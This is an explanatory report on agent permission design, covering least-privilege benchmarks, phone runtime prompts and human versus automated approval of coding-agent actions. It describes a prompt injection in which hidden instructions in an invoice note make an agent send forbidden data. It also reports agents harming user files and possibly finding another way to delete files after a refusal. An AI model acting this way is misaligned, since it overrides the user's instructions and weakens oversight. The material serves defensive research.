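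*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports high failure rates for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and files. In the first test, a model chooses one of 20 skills, which are written descriptions of what an agent may do and how. In the second, the model receives a skill and chooses tools for a request. Failure rates across the ten models ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% on the first test and from 45.2% to 66.6% on the second.

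Some of those failures are debatable. In the first test, the model isn't told to prefer less access, and the broadest email skill is described as needing fewer parameters. Failure rates on that test were 3.3–16.7% when requests made the necessary access clear and 75–87% when the wording suggested a broader scope than the task needed. A model that takes the broader wording literally is not obviously wrong. The second test counts a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference set, so an unnecessary but harmless extra read could count. The failure rates also include empty and unreadable answers.

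Models can also grant too little access. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes results from AuthBench, a benchmark in which models decide what access a coding task needs before it runs. Frontier models left out access the task required and granted access it didn't need.

### Scores that depend on someone's scale

Xu objects that such benchmarks impose an order that real services may not have. FORTIS puts every skill and tool on a scale from 0 to 4, and its designers ensured that each request had only one least-privileged answer. Yang and colleagues discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tools were more powerful. These choices make scoring possible but remove the cases where least privilege gives no clear answer.

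Two of the FORTIS researchers checked 200 answers and disagreed on 7, mostly about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones required less privilege. In the ToolPrivBench rerun, an independent rater's labels matched the study's for only 82% of 150 sampled tools. Most disagreements were about whether a tool writes or administers.

The objection doesn't invalidate the benchmarks' main finding. Almost anyone would prefer the HR form to a direct change in the employee database, because the form keeps the normal checks in place. The form also sends notifications that the database command doesn't, so neither tool does everything the other does, and footprints alone can't justify the preference. An imposed scale can capture this kind of judgment, as long as everyone knows whose judgment it is.

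Xu also tested how well models choose a grant when they can see the options. Xu gave six frontier models from different companies lists of sufficient grants for 285 Graph tasks that mixed minimal and larger grants, and told them to choose the one that gave the least additional authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

This is far better than the benchmark results, but the task was much easier. The models were told to minimize authority, every option was sufficient, and no tool failed. An agent doing real work has to write its own request. The result suggests that models can usually recognize an excessive grant when asked, which is consistent with the improvement Parkinson and colleagues got from an instruction.

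The models also made some poor choices, even though they almost always picked a minimal grant. They picked the grant with the fewest operations in only 74.1% of decisions. In 22.1%, they picked one that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures. Nearly all those choices were minimal, so a benchmark that checked only for minimality would have counted them as correct.

### What to show the person who approves

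If a task has several minimal grants, a screen that shows only one and calls it "the minimum" is misleading. Xu recommends showing the alternatives. For the BigQuery task, the approver would choose between BigQuery access that includes changing data and mostly read-only access to 27 services. A company with confidential files elsewhere in Google's cloud might choose the first, while one that bills customers from its BigQuery tables might choose the second. The software can't make that decision unless the company specifies which kind of harm it fears more.

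Whoever configures the software should also name the measure it uses, such as "fewest methods" or "fewest ways to change data", so that approvers at least know what it optimized. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose showing agents a cost for each permission, and acknowledge that this cost reflects an administrator's policy, not an objective amount of risk. Their example weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Applying the first two weights to Xu's counts, and ignoring administration, `bigquery` would score 574 and `cloud-platform.read-only` 687, so `bigquery` would look smaller. With a weight of 5 for writing, the scores would be 862 and 809, and the read-only scope would look smaller.

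Offering more options also gives people more to read, and few people read even one list of permissions. Software can first remove any grant that is no better than another on any measure and worse on at least one, since nobody who cares about those measures has a reason to choose it. In Xu's experiment with only minimal grants, one option was smallest on all four measures in 63.3% of decisions, so an approver who accepted those measures would not have had to choose between options. For the rest, an administrator could set a policy once, such as preferring grants that allow less data to be changed, and users would see a choice only when the policy left more than one option.

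Xu's experiments suggest that permission names alone are a poor basis for choosing a grant. When models saw only the names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When they also saw how many operations each grant allowed, this rose to 79.9%. The experiments involved only models, so they don't show whether people would choose better if they could see the alternatives.

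## The move from install-time lists to runtime prompts

Approvers have more trouble deciding what to grant before the software has done anything. Apple and Google eventually moved many of these decisions to when an app first tries to use the data. Later they let users limit how long a permission lasts.

### How phones and browsers changed

CommonsWare's *Android 6.0's Runtime Permissions System* (2016) lists the main complaints about Android's install screen. Users had to accept every permission or not install the app, and they could take a permission back only by uninstalling it. Developers could not make a permission optional or wait to request it until someone chose the feature that needed it, so everything was requested up front and the list looked alarming.

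iPhone apps, by contrast, could read some kinds of data without asking. In February 2012, Arun Thampi, a developer in Singapore, discovered that the social app Path was sending users' address books to its servers without their permission. *iOS 6 Tightens Grip on Apps' Access to Personal Data* (Jelea, 2012) describes the dispute that followed. iOS 6, released later that year, required apps to get the user's permission before reading contacts, calendars, reminders and photos. The release notes, which 9to5Mac quotes, also mention a settings page for switching access off and a "purpose" text that developers can add to the permission dialog.

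Google introduced runtime prompts with Android 6.0 in 2015, and its motives included convenience as well as privacy. *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* (Lake, 2015) told developers that people could start using an app without first accepting a list of permissions, and that updates would no longer stall until users approved new ones. *Marshmallow and User Data* (Smith and Hogben, 2016) added that developers could explain each request "without scaring users with a long list." In return, apps had to keep working when someone refused. According to *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), Google did not make the new system mandatory for all new apps and updates until about three years after introducing it.

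Android kept the manifest when it introduced runtime prompts. Developers still have to declare every permission in it, and an app can't request an undeclared permission at runtime. The manifest therefore became an upper limit on what the app could request, and the user decided on sensitive permissions one group at a time.

Google then let users limit when an app could use a permission. Android 10 let people share their location only while they were using the app. *11 Weeks of Android* (D'Silva, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) reports that users chose this option more than half the time. Android 11 added "Only this time" for location, camera and microphone. It also made apps request background location separately and sent users to the settings screen to approve it.

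Android 11 also started automatically withdrawing sensitive permissions from apps that haven't been used for a long time. The system notifies the user, and the app can ask for the permissions again the next time it is opened. D'Silva and colleagues explain that most users install more than 60 apps but regularly use only a third of them, so the rest were keeping access that didn't benefit the user. The feature covers only apps written for Android 11 or later, and an app with a good reason to keep its permissions can ask the user to exempt it.

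Both companies also reminded people about background location access they had already approved. On Android, more than 75% of the users who interacted with the reminder reduced or removed the app's access, though this excludes everyone who ignored it. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019) reports that Apple's reminders annoyed some people, who saw them every few days despite repeatedly choosing "always allow". It also cites a data company executive's estimate that the amount of location data apps collected in the background had fallen by 70% since iOS 13 came out. The reminders were probably not the only cause, since iOS 13 changed the location prompt too.

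Chrome kept its install-time dialog for extensions but let developers and users postpone part of the decision. An extension can list some permissions as optional and request them later, when the user clicks on something that needs them. Since Chrome 70 (2018), users have also been able to limit an extension to certain websites or let it read a page only when they click its icon. A user can confine a coupon finder to one shop even if its manifest requests access to every website.

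### The argument for asking at the moment of use

Suppose a bus app asks for the user's location when they tap "find stops nearby". They can see what the location is for, they have only one permission to think about, and if they refuse they can still look up a stop by name. On the old install screen, they would have seen location listed with several other permissions before opening the app.

People are poor at guessing which permissions an app will request before they have used it. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia et al., 2021) asked people at installation which permissions they thought the app needed. Among cases where a person expected a permission or the app requested it, both happened in only 7–20%, depending on the permission. Most mismatches were permissions that people expected but the app did not request during the study. People often found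 requests reasonable even if they hadn't foreseen them.

The theoretical basis for asking in context is *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which judges a flow of data by the norms of the setting where it occurs. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Similarly, a map app that reads the phone's location while giving directions respects the norms of its setting, but a game that reads it overnight probably doesn't.

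An ordinary manifest entry can't express this difference, because it names the app and the kind of data but not the situation. A runtime prompt does better because it appears in a situation the user can see. But the permission usually continues to apply in other situations, so the prompt helps only if those resemble the first.

### What 36 instrumented phones recorded

The week-long phone study by Wijesekera and colleagues measured how often apps used protected data and whether users could have known. The phones ran a modified Android 4.1 that logged every permission check, whether the screen was on, and whether the app was visible. Forty people moved their SIM cards and apps onto these phones in late 2014. The advertisement for the study did not mention privacy. Two people never returned their phones and two hardly used them, which left 36 participants.

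The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Only 12% came from an app the person was using at the time. Another 13% came from apps that were noticeable in some other way, such as a music player in the background. The remaining 75% were invisible to the user, and most of those happened while the screen was off.

Most of these requests were harmless. Invisible apps checked the state of the network connection 31,206 times per person per day, about once every three seconds. Location requests were more worrying. Android showed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps usually got the location from cell towers or nearby Wi-Fi networks instead, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

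At the end of the week, the participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used one of twelve sensitive permissions. They guessed what the app was doing, learned the answer, and said whether they would have prevented it. They would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests with screenshots (35%), and only six of the 36 participants would have allowed everything.

In just over half of those 149 cases, the participant thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. One wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." In about a third, the participant considered the data too private. Participants would have blocked 43% of requests from apps in the background, compared with 29% from apps they could see.

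Before learning which permission was requested, participants picked the right one out of five options in only 24% of the cases they later wanted to block, barely better than guessing. Without a notification, they could not have objected to most of these requests at the time.

Wijesekera and colleagues treat an information flow as appropriate if the user considers it appropriate. This makes contextual integrity measurable, but it replaces the norms of a setting with one person's wishes. Some participants may have misunderstood what an app needed. They also only said whether they would have blocked a request, and actually blocking it might have stopped the app from doing something they wanted.

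### Why phones could not ask every time

If people object to a third of requests, the obvious remedy is to ask them about every one. Wijesekera and colleagues tested whether this was feasible for the most sensitive permissions. They left out requests that exposed no data, such as checks on whether Wi-Fi was switched on. These are the remaining uses per person per day:

| Use | All | While the app was visible |
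|---|---|---|
| Getting the user's location | 4,639 | 758 |
| Reading text messages | 450 | 378 |
| Reading browser history | 14 | 12 |
| Sending text messages | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 5,111 | 1,155 |

That is 213 uses an hour, day and night, or one every 17 seconds. At five seconds per prompt, a user would spend about seven hours a day answering. More than three-quarters of the prompts would be for apps the user did not know were running. Prompting only for visible apps would still take more than an hour and a half a day.

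Choosing more carefully which requests to ask about would not have solved the problem either. The researchers trained a statistical model on the participants' answers to predict which requests each person would want to block. The model flagged about 1,790 requests a day, so a system that asked only about those would still interrupt its user for two and a half hours a day.

These totals combine permissions used at very different rates. Location accounts for 91% of the uses, but an app that follows someone's route may read it hundreds of times for one purpose, so a single prompt could cover the whole trip. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest asking once for each new combination of app, data and situation, but they didn't measure how many combinations a user would encounter. Apps sent texts only eight times a day, so Android could have asked about each message without overwhelming anyone. Confirming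 every use is realistic for rare actions with serious consequences, but not for routine data reads.

Apple and Google chose to ask on first use and remember the answer. Wijesekera and colleagues considered this inadequate, because someone might approve a request that made sense at the time without realizing that the app would keep using the data in the background. An option to allow location access only while the app is in use later fixed part of this problem.

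### How people answered the prompts

Two studies recorded people's permission decisions on their own phones after runtime prompts became standard. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) covered 157 people in the United States over six weeks. Cao and colleagues followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. In both studies, participants installed an app that logged their decisions and asked about some of those decisions immediately afterwards.

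Bonné and colleagues' participants refused 16% of 2,676 requests, and Cao and colleagues' refused a similar 16.7% of 36,152. In the larger study, people refused 30% of microphone requests but only 12% of storage requests, and the refusal rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina among the nine countries the researchers compared. Both studies probably underestimate refusals in the general population, since people who object strongly to data collection are unlikely to install an app that watches their screen.

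These rates are about half the 35% that Wijesekera and colleagues found. Part of the gap is probably because people refuse less when they want to use an app than they say they would block. The requests also differed. The participants with instrumented phones judged individual uses of a permission, including some in the background, while a runtime prompt usually appears the first time an app requests a permission, when the user has the app open.

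People mostly gave sensible reasons. In the smaller study, they could choose several for each decision. For refusals, the most common reasons were that the app shouldn't need the permission (41%), that it would probably work without it (40%), and that they could always grant it later (40%). The last two would have made no sense on Android's old install screen. For approvals, 68% of answers cited a feature the person wanted to use. People said they wanted the dialog to go away for only 10% of approvals and 13% of refusals, although they may not like to admit that.

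Cao and colleagues found that people refused 26.9% of requests they described as unexpected and 12.2% of those they had expected. This fits contextual integrity well, but people reported these expectations after deciding, so some may have called a request unexpected to justify refusing it. The expectations people reported at installation avoid that problem, and the difference was smaller when measured that way, with people refusing 14.2% of unexpected requests and 10.2% of expected ones.

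Some approvals were reluctant. Bonné and colleagues' participants said 10% of the time, immediately after approving a request, that they minded giving the app access. At the end of the study, they said they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions the researchers asked about. This doesn't show that they changed their minds about the same decisions, because the final survey included permissions from before the study and described them more concretely. For example, it mentioned an app seeing the user's photos, where Android's dialog had mentioned storage. Some participants had probably not understood what they were approving.

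Cao and colleagues' participants would also have preferred a temporary permission for 24% of the requests they approved. Those who already had Android 10 limited two-thirds of their location approvals to when the app was open. People evidently granted more access than they wanted when they could only choose yes or no.

### Whether explanations help

Android's permission dialog has fixed wording, so developers who want to explain a request have to build a separate screen. Cao and colleagues report that people refused 7.1% of requests with such an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. The difference remained after they controlled for country, permission type, app and other factors.

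But these rates leave out many refusals. If a user taps "Not now" on an app's own screen, the app may never show Android's dialog. The researchers found 540 such refusals in English, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a decision in Android's dialog. Adding the 540 would raise the refusal rate for explained requests from 7% to about 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. This estimate is rough, because one explanation can cover several requests and the same person may tap "Not now" repeatedly, but it still makes the reported benefit doubtful.

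An experiment by Elbitar and colleagues gives better evidence. In it, 473 people tried interactive mock-ups of phone apps. Each person saw four apps, which requested permissions either at launch or when a feature needed them, with or without an explanation. According to their statistical model, people granted 74% of requests made at launch without an explanation, and 92% of those made with an explanation when a feature needed the permission. Explanations had a larger effect than timing. They also made people feel better informed, especially at launch, when there were few other clues about what the permission was for.

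Participants who felt informed did not necessarily understand the request. When the researchers asked what an explanation had said, only 49% of the answers were even partly right, and 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the explanation, when the app's developer had. The explanations in the experiment were accurate, but Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong. Nothing in the experiment suggests that false explanations are less persuasive than true ones, so explanations may help dishonest developers as well as honest ones.

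### Asking for everything at launch

Developers can also lose the advantage of asking in context by requesting permissions as soon as the app opens. Elbitar and colleagues used a program to run nearly 8,000 popular apps and triggered 2,569 permission requests, about 70% of them at launch. The true share is probably lower, because the program often couldn't get past login screens to the features that would have triggered later requests. Only 16% of the requests came with an explanation, and about half of those explanations just said that the app needed the permission to work properly.

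Some early requests are reasonable. Google advised developers to ask up front for permissions whose purpose is obvious, such as the camera in a camera app. But an app that shows five dialogs before its first screen has recreated the install-time list. The user can refuse each permission separately, which is an improvement, but knows little more than before about why the app wants them.

Even a well-timed request can lead users to grant more access than they intended. Hong, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android*, point out that once an app has access to data, it can use it for several purposes. Android also doesn't distinguish between the app's own code and third-party code inside it. Someone who shares their location to get a weather forecast may therefore also be sharing it with an advertising company.

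People used the choice that runtime prompts gave them. About half of Bonné and colleagues' participants refused at least one permission in six weeks, whereas only five of the 25 people in the 2012 laboratory study could describe ever cancelling an installation over permissions. The prompts did less to help people understand what they were allowing. In Shen and colleagues' survey, which used runtime dialogs, few people could say everything a permission group allowed. The refusal rates also don't show whether people refused the right requests, because neither field study checked which apps misused participants' data.

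### Which of these conditions an agent meets

Phones need few prompts because the list of sensitive permissions is short and the same for every app. Agents generally have no such list, because each MCP developer defines their own tools.

Prompts on phones are also rare. A typical participant made 17 decisions in six weeks in one field study and 21 in 30 days in the other, or less than one a day. An agent could come close to that rate if it asked only the first time it used each tool. But approving all 300 tools in a large catalog once would take as many decisions as a phone user makes in one to two years. Most agents would need far fewer because they use only some of their tools, though many of the prompts would probably come in the first few days.

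Users also learn less about an agent's later behavior from first-use approval. When someone lets an agent send one email to a colleague, that approval may cover every email it sends afterwards, to any address and with any attachment. Asking about each message would avoid this and might be practical for an agent that sends eight a day, but asking about each file would not be practical for an agent that reads thousands. Automatic removal of unused permissions should transfer more easily to agents, since the host application can record which tools the agent calls and withdraw the rest without asking anyone. The user would then just need to re-approve a tool they use once a year.

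Finally, a phone user is normally looking at the app when it asks for a permission. Android doesn't let background services request permissions, so the dialog comes from an app the person has just been using, and they have often tapped the button that led to the request. The user of a chat agent that answers one question at a time is also present and knows what they asked for, but the agent chose the tool and the user may not see why. An agent working through a long task in the background has no user watching. If it needs a permission overnight, it has to stop until someone responds or continue under a permission it already has.

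## Approval prompts for agent actions

A phone user answers less than one permission prompt a day, but a coding agent may try to run a hundred commands in a morning. Its developers therefore have to choose which commands need the user's approval.

### Four patterns and how often they interrupt

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four approval patterns. With approval per call, the user sees each tool call and its arguments and has to allow it before it runs. Claude works this way when someone connects their own MCP server. With approval for risky actions only, the agent works freely inside a boundary and asks before crossing it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox and asks before leaving it or using the network. With approval at connection, the user accepts a set of scopes when linking a service such as Gmail, and later calls run without a prompt. In the last pattern, common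 in agents that people build with their own tools, nobody approves anything while the agent works.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally fell between the first two patterns. By default, it asked before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Users can't always tell which pattern applies. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Claude sometimes skipped the prompt even for tools set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's log listed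 the call as not requiring approval.

The number of prompts per working day depends mostly on how much the agent does. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions an engineer at the software company Gusto who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. That is about 14 per working day if the count ran to early August. If each session had 70 actions, which is a guess, the agent would take roughly 1,000 actions a day.

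*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of risky actions in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of those, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that people spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each.

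| Pattern | Prompts per 1,000 actions | Time at 8 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Risky actions only | 72 | 10 minutes |
| Once at connection | None, unless the user links a new service that day | Seconds |
| Never | None | None |

These are estimates for a very heavy user. Someone whose agent takes 50 actions a day would see 50 prompts under the first pattern and about 4 under the second. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the 7.2% share of risky actions depends on how the company sets up the sandbox. But the gap between the first two rows is so large that it would remain even if either assumption were far off.

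### What Claude Code users do with their prompts

The best figures on how people respond to such prompts at work come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Phone users in the two field studies approved about 84%.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt.

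These rules can allow far more than they seem to. If a user allows every command that starts with `python`, the agent can write a script that uploads the user's passwords and then run it without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has one that can run any code. In the second, about half do, or roughly a quarter of active users. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`.

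Anthropic published its figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check by default, so it had a reason to choose figures that make prompts look bad. Some of the bypassed sessions probably also ran on isolated machines where a mistake would do little harm, but others clearly did not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce.

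### One dangerous command

A high approval rate doesn't show whether people would notice a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

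Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated check, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It stopped 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed 6 that testers blocked. Another 110 got past both. Adding a tester's review to each automated one would therefore have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. *Habituation*, in which people respond less to a signal after seeing it many times without consequence, would produce such a decline. But different testers saw the command at different points, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose those points at random. If people who click quickly also got through more prompts, the later group would have contained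 more of them, and habituation would not explain the whole decline.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it too. A shorter session or fewer prompts would not have made them reliable reviewers.

The larger problem with the study is that the testers had little reason to care, since neither the code nor the disk at risk was theirs. A developer whose laptop holds the company's passwords might read approval prompts more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

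Because each person was tested on only one command, the result also can't show whether one person in seven reads every prompt or everyone reads one prompt in seven. A company could rely on some of the people only in the first case. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers blocked, so it is hard to tell whether the 143 recognized the danger or were just quick to refuse commands.

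The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. The comparison with the automated check is more reliable, because developers with something at stake would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to sharing data.

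In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), who coined "lethal trifecta", agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior. However, he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Anthropic had conceded in the earlier post that the automated check is arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

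### Why people miss rare threats

Human reviewers looked much better in a browser game where players approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats.

This doesn't mean players were five times as good as Anthropic's testers. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the aim was to find them. A typical run lasted about ten decisions, so players didn't have to stay alert through 50 dull ones. The commands were also different, and the players had chosen to play a game about security.

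One reason the share of threats matters is the effort it takes to find each one. If reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds, a player who reads every prompt spends about a minute and a half per threat, because about one prompt in three is a threat. If only one in 100 were a threat, the same care would take 50 minutes per threat. Few people will keep that up while trying to finish something else.

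The other reason is false alarms. Suppose a reviewer catches two-thirds of threats and also blocks a fifth of safe commands. In 100 commands from the game, they would stop about 23 threats and 13 safe commands, so most of their refusals would be right. If only one command in 100 were a threat, they would block about 20 safe commands in every 100 and catch the threat two times in three. About 97% of their refusals would then be mistakes, each of which would hold up their own work. A sensible reviewer would start approving commands they were unsure about, including some threats.

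False alarms were common in the game. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, some by blocking everything, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Players also missed some kinds of threat more often than others. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35% of commands that tried to access things outside the task, such as the file where a developer keeps cloud passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in the agent's history just above the prompt.

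### What the prompt shows

Some approval prompts would fool even an attentive reader because they leave out what makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the prompt doesn't show that the file contains data the user said not to send.

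Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt, and had each make 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
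| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the last prompt, a reviewer would read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. It was 7.9 points better than the full log after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, the two prompts did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

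These results suggest that people can catch harmful actions when they have the relevant facts. The volunteers stopped three-quarters of the harmful actions and still approved most of the legitimate ones. But half of the requests were harmful, an even higher share than in the game, and the volunteers had nothing else to do. Reviewing the 72 risky actions in the heavy user's day would take about 40 minutes at 33 seconds each.

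Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry, who are closer to the likely users of a general assistant, to supervise a simulated agent for one scripted day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. That figure may understate their performance, because nearly all of them approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding the call, they blocked about 68%.

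Another 35 people in the study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Overall they blocked only about 40% of such actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules. Yan can't explain why, but "ask" evidently felt cautious even though it only postponed the decision.

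### What developers say about their own reviewing

Two surveys from 2026 covered how developers handle approval prompts in their own projects, where they do have something at stake. Developers probably overstate how careful they are, as phone users did, so their admissions of carelessness are more informative than their claims to be careful.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. This supports the habituation result and doesn't depend on how Anthropic's vendor timed its command. One interviewee complained that the agent stops being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

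More than three-quarters of them said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is encouraging, but the extra scrutiny depends on the danger being visible in the request, and it isn't visible in `npm run analyze` or `report.csv`.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Among developers who thoroughly review most of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

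Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more carefully either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who delegate the most probably both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, which seems likelier than that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Either way, a training course on agent risks looks like a weak remedy.

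The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study which found that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped reading individual requests because they watch the work as a whole.

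### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely.

Users may be better at judging plans than individual commands, because a plan describes the work in terms they already know. Someone who asked for a faster login page can tell that a plan to replace the whole database is wrong, but may have no idea whether a particular shell command is. There are also far fewer plans than commands, so users spend more time on each plan.

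But the low rejection rate for single actions may be correct. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve most of it. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which is not subject to boredom, denied only 7 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox (about 1%) in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues. Claude Code's users reject a larger share, about 3%. The two products require approval for different things, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but they make it hard to infer inattention from a 97% approval rate alone. The planted command is much better evidence of inattention, because everyone should have refused it.

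The 39% doesn't measure attention to safety either. People turn down plans for many reasons, probably mostly to do with the quality of the work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. People who ask for a plan also often already want to discuss it. Planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many reviewers catch it would settle whether they pay attention to safety, but nobody appears to have done this.

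Refusing a single action is also a clumsy way to object to a plan. A user who denies one deletion command may mean that the command is wrong or that the agent shouldn't delete anything. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people say which. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to delete the same files, and the user gets another prompt.

Some products already ask for approval of larger units of work. Devin, another coding agent, stops for approval of its plan and again when it submits its finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Many others run from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared that approach with confirmations partway through a task, and Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred the confirmations. A check at the end can catch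 mistakes in code before it is released, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

A plan has a more basic weakness as a security measure, because the user approves it before the agent has read anything an attacker wrote. In the invoice example, the plan would have been to reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals, and any reviewer would have approved it before the hidden instructions took effect. Approval protects the user only if something then stops the agent from departing from the plan.

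## What an enforced manifest stops and what it does not

An enforced manifest can limit an agent without anyone watching, because the system blocks undeclared actions regardless of what the agent has read since the user approved its plan. This protects the user only if the system actually blocks every undeclared action and an attacker can't do harm with declared actions alone. Bühler and colleagues tested both conditions with AgentBound, the system that confined the documentation agent's two servers.

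### From eighteen entries to a closed container

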